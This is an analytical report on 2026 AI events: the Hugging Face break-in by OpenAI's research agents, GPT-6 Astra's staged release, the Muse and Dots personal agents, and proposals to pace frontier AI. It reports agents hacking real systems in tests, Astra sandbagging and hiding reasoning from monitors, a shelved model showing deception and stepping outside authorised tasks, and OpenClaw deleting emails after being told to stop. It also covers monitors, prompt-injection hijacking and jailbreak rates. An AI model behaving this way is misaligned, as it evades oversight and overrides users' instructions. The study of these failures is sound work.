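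OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, which is impossible if a model refuses to attack anything. It also did not run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. METR and Redwood Research could not check the estimate because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well safeguards worked.

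### What staging public access leaves out

Releasing an agent to a small group first limits how many users it can harm while its developer is still learning about it. That protection did not apply at Hugging Face, because the main model had no outside users. The risk there depended on how many agents were running, what they could access and whether anyone was monitoring them.

Developers test a model before release to find out whether releasing it is safe. Testing a dangerous ability thoroughly means running the model with its protections removed, so the most dangerous version of a model may be the one in the laboratory. Delaying a release to run more of these tests protects future users, but it isn't automatically the cautious choice, because it exposes everyone else for longer unless the developer can reliably contain the model.

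OpenAI's written policy had the same gap. Its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment once a model reaches the High level, but during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's requirement to report serious incidents may not cover the research model either.

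In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, which makes the incident harder to dismiss as one company's mistake.

To cover the whole risk, a developer would stage internal access in the same way as public access. It would start with few agents, short tasks and no connection to anything valuable, and relax each limit only when the evidence justified it. It would also decide in advance who can stop a test. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, and now bars staff from using a model of Astra's class until the model has passed an alignment evaluation. Staff are also expected to pause the work if a monitor raises its most serious alert and nobody can show within 30 minutes that it is false.

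Competition makes such internal stages harder to keep. Hardly anyone outside a company can see that it has skipped a precaution in its own laboratory, whereas customers and journalists notice when it releases a model too early. Taking the precaution also immediately slows the research that produces the next model.

### GPT-6 Astra from August 7 to its release

OpenAI was already testing its next model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

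On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown that had begun after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Such training often involves agents that use tools. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

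The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to do their work. A company with enough chips to run 100 agents with monitoring could run about 120 without it. This is a sizeable disadvantage against a rival that doesn't monitor, and it is permanent, unlike the effect of a two-week pause.

Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival kept going, which the simple race models would not predict. OpenAI had unusual reasons to do so, because the break-in was public knowledge and the company's own framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The written rule and the embarrassing failure together apparently outweighed competition for a few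 weeks, but nobody knows whether the rule alone would have done so.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had found flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, and published comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) added another comparison two days later.

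| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems during very hard hacking tasks, without production safeguards | 56% of tests | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding-agent tasks | (Basis for comparison) | About half as many |

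The first result means the share of tricks that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, somebody would still have about an even chance of getting past the model's refusals after eight tries. OpenAI also runs filters and reviews suspicious accounts, so the 8.5% doesn't measure how many attacks would get past all three defenses.

The second result is harder to interpret because OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, while it was training its models against the behaviour behind the incident. Astra may therefore have learned to avoid this particular failure without becoming equally reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to deliberately do badly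 on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it takes the trend seriously. The findings make every good result from a monitored test, including the smaller number of flags, somewhat less reassuring.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning about the model, starting with a limited set of vetted organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and outside developers would follow "in the coming days".

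Those users got a version of Astra without some of its cybersecurity functions. It can review code and repair flaws, but it refuses more advanced tasks such as writing an exploit to prove a flaw is real, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI reserved the full functions for a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and told reporters it would do so once Astra had "the right calibration", but gave no figure for that.

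The three main releases of these months followed a pattern:

| Model | First outside users | General release | What most users still don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, April 7 | As Fable 5, nine weeks later | Direct answers to certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations, June 26 | 13 days later | Prohibited cyber help |
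| GPT-6 Astra | Vetted organisations, September 3 | Within days, as OpenAI planned | Advanced cyber functions |

Selected users had exclusive access for a shorter time with each release, but the limits on what everyone else could do with the model had no end date. By September, OpenAI was releasing one model to nearly everyone and releasing its most dangerous abilities separately, in stages. This makes commercial sense because most customers want help with documents and programming and will hardly notice the missing functions. But it makes the public's safety depend on refusals and filters. Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview in April, but by September they could subscribe, use Astra and keep looking for a way around its limits.

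The limits also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because the logs it submitted were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents, meanwhile, were running with reduced refusals. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users, but applying to the programme during an attack is too late. OpenAI also warned that Astra's monitors might interrupt harmless jobs, including long ones unrelated to security.

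Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. The vetted defenders are therefore also valuable customers, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason, separate from safety, to admit more of them.

It is hard to tell whether rivals influenced Astra's release date. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, so OpenAI had reason not to wait any longer. But it had already delayed the release by some weeks, which a spokesperson attributed to the pause after Hugging Face and to extra safety work. Later in September, OpenAI used Astra as the model behind Dots.

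### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

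Shelving a model is stronger evidence of restraint than a small preview, because a company can open a preview for commercial reasons but gains no customers from a model it shelves. The decision also shows that OpenAI can still stop a release because of laboratory tests, even though it stresses what such tests miss when it argues for iterative deployment. However, OpenAI gave up less than it would have a month earlier, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra.

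In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), about a month later than OpenAI had planned.

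## 2026: personal agents from OpenClaw to Muse and Dots

Personal agents reached the public while developers were restricting their most capable models. A personal agent keeps running between conversations and works across one person's accounts. Programmers were the first to adopt them, in early 2026, through OpenClaw, a free program that no large company controlled. Meta released Muse to the American public on September 8. OpenAI released Dots on September 29 but limited it to its more expensive plans for the first nine weeks.

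### OpenClaw: an agent without stages

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it spread quickly among programmers in late January 2026. It connects a language model such as Claude or GPT to the user's own computer, and the user sends it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Depending on the setup, it can read and change files, run commands, operate a browser, and use email and calendars. It also checks for work at regular intervals, so it can act without a new message.

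Anyone could download and alter the program, so nobody could release it in stages. Each user decided how much access to give it, and could allow far more than OpenAI had allowed Operator a year earlier.

Security problems soon appeared. One flaw let an attacker take over the agent, and through it the computer, if the user opened a malicious link. OpenClaw's developers fixed it at the end of January. Days later, the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons shared for OpenClaw and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious.

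The agent could also do damage without an attacker. In February Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It started deleting emails anyway and kept going after Yue messaged it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it. Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

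OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February to work on personal agents, and he said that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. Dots and Muse both keep OpenClaw's chat interface, memory and ability to work between conversations, but they run the agent on a cloud computer instead of the user's own. OpenClaw's security problems may have influenced that choice, although OpenAI had already hosted Operator's browser itself.

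OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many technically skilled people will accept serious risks for a useful agent, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. The day after Muse's launch, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) still described agents like OpenClaw as popular with developers but not widely adopted. Millions of people signed up for Muse within weeks. The public may have stayed away from earlier agents more because they were hard to install than because people were reluctant to connect their accounts, but some may also have waited for better safeguards.

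### Muse and Dots compared

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) set out most of the terms on which the two agents launched.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 8, 2026 | September 29, 2026 |
| First users | The public in the United States | Adults on the Pro plan, outside most of Europe, or on Business Premium |
| Price at launch | Free for most uses, with paid plans for more | One dot included in the plan (Pro starts at $100 a month) |
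| Connections | Email and other apps the user chooses, WhatsApp, Stripe's payment service Link | Apps the user chooses, Slack, Microsoft Teams, OpenAI's programming and office tools |
| Work without a new request | Pursues the user's goals after the user closes the app, and makes suggestions | Pursues the user's goals between conversations, and gets in touch when something needs attention |
| Asks first | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something | Before sensitive actions, such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software |
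| Monitoring | A separate agent checks everything Muse sends to the internet | Automated checks for safety risks |

The approval rules may be more alike than they look, because both companies gave examples rather than complete lists. OpenAI's examples don't include sending email, but a dot's owner can write a rule requiring permission for it.

Both agents can do things without a new request, but an unrequested suggestion is much less risky than an unrequested action. Muse might turn a recipe its user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, which the user can ignore. Meta wrote that Muse also "advances the work on its own" once it has a goal. That work can include filling in forms and negotiating. Someone who asks Muse to sell a car has approved the goal, but probably hasn't thought about each message to each buyer.

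Muse's most unusual safeguard is a separate agent called Sentinel. Meta runs it on the same cloud machine as Muse but walled off from it, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. An attacker who hijacks Muse through a hidden instruction must also get the resulting action past Sentinel. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. This should work well against a hijacked agent that tries to send mail from an account it may only read. It would do less against the rice seller who wants a shopping agent to choose a particular brand, because the user did ask for rice and the order looks normal.

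OpenAI described a different check when it released GPT-6 Astra, the model on which Dots launched. It said a monitor looks for signs that an agent has misinterpreted its instructions, and can pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do. This addresses the kind of failure Yue had with OpenClaw, where the agent could delete emails but had lost the instruction to wait for approval.

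Meta limited Muse's launch to one country and postponed support for the password manager 1Password and a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds. But from the first day, Muse could shop for anyone who signed up. Meta did not begin with a preview for a small audience, as OpenAI had with Operator and Anthropic had with Claude for Chrome.

### How OpenAI widened Dots

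OpenAI added features to Dots before offering the product to more people. On October 28 it began letting American Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots, which could also send updates unprompted. On November 13 it added ChatGPT Wallet, also for American Pro subscribers. Before a dot pays, its owner sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. This gives the owner a chance to catch a mistake, such as the wrong brand of rice. On November 19 OpenAI connected Dots to users' health data, so that a dot could suggest a new time for a workout that clashed with a meeting.

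Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got Dots on December 2, along with users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI described Pro subscribers as eager early adopters who had helped it make Dots more reliable and capable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Adding permissions while the audience was small fits a staged release. However, Wallet had been out for only 19 days and the health connection for 13, so there was little time to learn from either. Early adopters may also be better than the average Plus subscriber at noticing when an agent goes wrong.

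OpenAI's public explanations were more specific about how Dots became affordable enough for Plus than about how they became reliable and safe enough. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had told Fortune a month earlier that wider access would require a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI then began sending some of the dots' tasks to cheaper models than GPT-6 Astra. It said one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost about a seventh as much as Astra on harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries. On reliability, Forlini reports a general assurance from the company but no failure rate.

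A company can loosen a safeguard as well as tighten it after seeing how people use its product. On September 14, two weeks before Dots launched, OpenAI changed the default for new health connections in ChatGPT so that ChatGPT could use the data when relevant without asking each time. Sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to somebody, still required permission. OpenAI's justification was that more than 70% of its health users had already chosen this setting. If new users have the same preferences, up to three in ten will start with a looser setting than they would have picked. The setting's popularity is good evidence that people find it convenient, but most of them can't know how often it leads to harm.

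### What the user numbers count

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave analysts that figure and said a quarter of these people used Muse daily.

Earlier figures measured other things. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people had downloaded the app more than 5 million times by October 1. Download counts can miss people who use Muse only through the web or WhatsApp, and can count someone with a phone and a tablet twice. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and over 4 million used it in some way. So roughly a million people a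 week used Muse without prompting it. Whether they were active users depends on whether reading an agent's suggestion counts as using it, a question that hardly arises with a chatbot.

Zuckerberg added that Muse was at more than twice the starting level of Threads, Meta's social network. He may have been referring to how many early users kept coming back. The comparison can't be about the number of accounts, because Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in its first five days in 2023.

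A count of Dots accounts would not be comparable with any of these numbers, because until December a dot required an expensive plan, whereas Muse was free to try. A smaller group of paying users could easily use their agents more, and bring in more money, than a larger group that signed up out of curiosity.

Revenue is hard to compare because the two companies charge for different things. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. If Muse completed a million such purchases a month and Meta took 2%, Meta would earn about $4 million a month, as much as OpenAI gets from 200,000 Plus subscriptions. But those subscribers are also paying for the rest of ChatGPT, so OpenAI could credit Dots only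 with revenue from people who joined or stayed because of them. These figures exclude the cost of running the agents, which is high for both companies.

Meta's plan also gives it a financial interest in how approvals work. If it earns a fee only when a sale goes through, it loses money whenever a shopper hesitates at a confirmation screen and abandons the purchase. In the first week, purchases exceeded expectations, and Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

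Instinct, a startup whose agent has the same name, competes with both. Its valuation quadrupled to $10 billion in the week that Dots launched, little more than a month after its previous funding round, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in autonomous AI push*. A valuation reflects expected earnings rather than the current number of users, but this one suggests that investors thought a newcomer could still win a large share of the market after Meta's launch. They would have had less reason to think so if they expected the first large company to keep its users by making it inconvenient to switch.

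### Did Muse hasten Dots?

The press presented Dots as a response to Muse. For example, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) described Dots as an assistant meant to compete with Meta's. Dots came out exactly three weeks after Muse, which might suggest that OpenAI rushed.

OpenAI almost certainly did not choose the launch date of Dots in response to Muse. It unveiled Dots at DevDay, its annual developer conference, which about 2,500 people attended. OpenAI (2026) had asked people to save September 29 before it opened applications, and it could hardly have organised an event of that size in three weeks. The conference programme also listed a session with a "persistent personal agent", but OpenAI could have added that description after September 8, so it is weak evidence of an earlier plan. Steinberger's hiring in February is better evidence, because it shows OpenAI was working towards personal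 agents seven months before the launch.

OpenAI could also have known what Meta was building before Muse launched. Zuckerberg had discussed personal agents on earnings calls, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, mentioned them again six days before the launch in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Any pressure from Meta could therefore have started months earlier, which the three-week gap would not show.

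Muse could still have affected how much OpenAI tried to finish by September 29. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source at OpenAI who says that teams had worked long hours in recent weeks to prepare more than 20 launches, and that the company had frozen most major launches for two weeks so that it could present everything together. The long hours could reflect a rush to answer Meta or just an ordinary deadline. The freeze is evidence against a rush, since it means that OpenAI held back some products it might have released sooner. The account doesn't indicate whether Dots were ready early or only just in time.

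The event showed some signs of haste. Live demonstrations failed repeatedly when the agents didn't deliver spoken updates, and an employee blamed the decision to roll out all the updates at once. Saving everything for one day would have caused this problem with or without a rival. Altman told the audience that Dots had been through safety testing and ran on the OpenAI model that follows human directions most closely. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, and was still trying to establish everything its agents had done in that summer's incidents. So OpenAI was willing to launch an agent on schedule, but not to run it on a model that had failed its alignment tests.

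Muse's growth to millions of users gave OpenAI a strong competitive reason to offer Dots to everybody, but OpenAI kept it on its expensive plans until December. Computing costs partly explain this restraint, as they do with many of OpenAI's limited releases. Still, at least for nine weeks, competition from a free product did not lead OpenAI to make Dots as widely available.

The December expansion may owe more to competition. In *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, Faisal (2026) considers the timing deliberate because it let OpenAI reach European consumers before Muse or Claude Duet, a personal agent that Anthropic had released as a research preview on October 21. OpenAI said its models had become cheap enough, which is consistent with what it had said a month earlier. Both explanations could be true, since a company with no rivals might have kept the savings rather than expand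 access.

OpenAI could also have influenced when Meta launched. Once OpenAI had announced its conference, Meta knew when a competing agent was likely to appear and had a reason to launch first. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as long in development, and no published evidence shows that Meta hurried it. To tell whether either company influenced the other, one would need the launch dates each had planned before learning of the other's product.

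## September to December 2026: proposals to slow down together

While OpenAI and Meta were competing to sign up users for personal agents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. They mostly meant slowing the development of new models, not the release of finished products. A company can keep training models while withholding them from customers, or it can pause training and still offer an existing agent to millions more people. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers on December 2, two days after its leaders proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

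### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing down so that safeguards can keep up. One reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In mid-August, Anthropic was still saying that it did not need to slow down.

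Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. This resembles OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, but Amodei adds that developers need enough time between systems to learn.

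His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do even if other companies didn't. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

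In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he proposed five elements for a US law:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
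- Companies pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei's proposal would let the government block internal training as well as commercial releases, but only through a well-defined process. He may have added that condition because Anthropic lost two models overnight in June to an order based on no published standard. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new law.

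### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei announced three voluntary measures in November, and they slow different things.

| Anthropic's decision | What it slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Development of that model | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models |
| Pause general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Product release | Training and internal use |
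| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Development of later models | Other uses of the new model |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

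The commercial cost could be large. A frontier version launched six weeks late would forgo about a third of the revenue share it would otherwise have had, based on the rate at which such versions lose share on OpenRouter. But starting training later need not delay the launch by the same amount.

The pause on general release protects the public from misuse of new models, but does not address failures during internal use, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The 14-day wait addresses these failures more directly because it gives staff time to study a new model before it helps build another. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it is a weaker commitment than a permanent rule.

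### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group uses its model of AI progress to compare when AI reaches a milestone with and without a given policy, then reports the median of a wide range of results. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

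A six-week delay in starting a training run sets the model back by only a few days because research continues during the delay. In an invented example, a training run takes 100 days and each week of research shortens it by 5%. Waiting six weeks cuts the run to about 74 days, so the model arrives about 16 days late instead of 42. The company can also improve its existing models while it waits, which further reduces the effect of the delay.

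By the same modelling, the shorter 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply again to each new model. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The figures for the legal wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

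These estimates measure only time. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal during the six weeks, that protection could last as long as the model does, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. Judging the benefit would require knowing what the company fixed, which a model of AI progress can't show.

Amodei also argues that one company's restraint can change what others do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, but concedes that leading also speeds everyone up.

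There is some evidence of such copying. Altman promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators the day Amodei announced it (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). But a company gives up much less by promising access than by delaying a model. OpenAI had also paused some of its own training in August, before Amodei's first essay, so alarm over Hugging Face may have encouraged restraint more than Anthropic's example did.

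### OpenAI's proposal for rising limits

On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before moving past each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal applies staged release to development, with stages based on capability instead of the number of users.

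Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had suggested measuring those steps by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and a lower score is better. The test shows the model a text one fragment at a time and records the probability the model gave to each fragment that came next.

Suppose a model gives the next three correct fragments probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 10%, the same as if each probability had been about 46%. Perplexity is 1 divided by that 46%, or about 2.15, as if the model were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 0.77 here.

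overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the losses that Pachocki published. The last column converts them into typical probabilities.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

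Pachocki doesn't know what those further capabilities will be. He wants companies to stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. That milestone is more specific than the condition OpenAI had set for widening access to Operator, but a company would still need a test to show that the new monitors worked well enough.

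### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he includes Anthropic's loss curve and welcomes work on shared measures, but describes three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists figures that Kaplan used to show the problem. The capability index is Anthropic's own.

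| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow the arrival of OpenAI's reasoning models and the agents built on them.

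Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. Comparing companies is harder still, since each measures loss on its own private code and divides text into fragments differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word, which lowers its loss per fragment. For example, if one company divides a passage into 100 fragments and has a loss of 0.80 per fragment, its total loss is 80. A rival that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 130 fragments has a loss of about 0.62 per fragment. The rival would appear to have passed the level where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, even though its model is no better.

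Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found flawed rewards in its training, which lends some support to his warning.

A limit on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked at reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, especially if companies facing a limit put all their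 effort into other methods.

Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but it would also give companies more measurements to argue about.

### Critics who want more, and critics who doubt the motive

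Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

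The disagreement depends on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. Neither can show how long the research will take. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than base rules on the safety of each model, because the science of assessing risks is still too weak to settle disputes.

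Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, in Mowshowitz's view, so improving them doesn't make up for the faster race. Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Anthropic would therefore have to argue that leading gives it enough additional influence to outweigh how much it speeds up the race.

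Other critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) reports the related complaint that safety rules would protect the largest companies' position against smaller rivals.

How plausible this is depends on the rule. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they could well protect the leaders. A common limit on capability would do the reverse, since the leaders would reach it first and the others could catch up while the leaders waited. An agreement that every company slow down by the same proportion would preserve the leaders' position, so it would deserve more suspicion. Both companies also had money at stake in how investors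 saw them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported in September that both were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, but can forbid competitors from agreeing to do so. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from the US government so that companies could discuss pacing. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

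On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the subscribers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and several executives who voiced the same fear in the same week may have reached it separately. A public promise to wait if a rival also waits could help both companies be careful, but it looks more like an agreement than an unconditional promise does.

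What the companies agree on probably matters too. Setting a common earliest release date for the next agent would clearly leave customers with fewer products, while sharing a method for detecting hijacked agents need not. Customers would notice slower development less, but it could eventually reduce their choice as well. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, so it would not obviously cover an agreement to slow down.

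Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could describe which kinds of cooperation are legally safe without giving the companies general permission to coordinate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That supports Altman's view on ordinary safety work. Amodei's request makes more sense for a limit on the speed of development, where misjudging the law could be expensive.

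### How outside assessors could verify restraint

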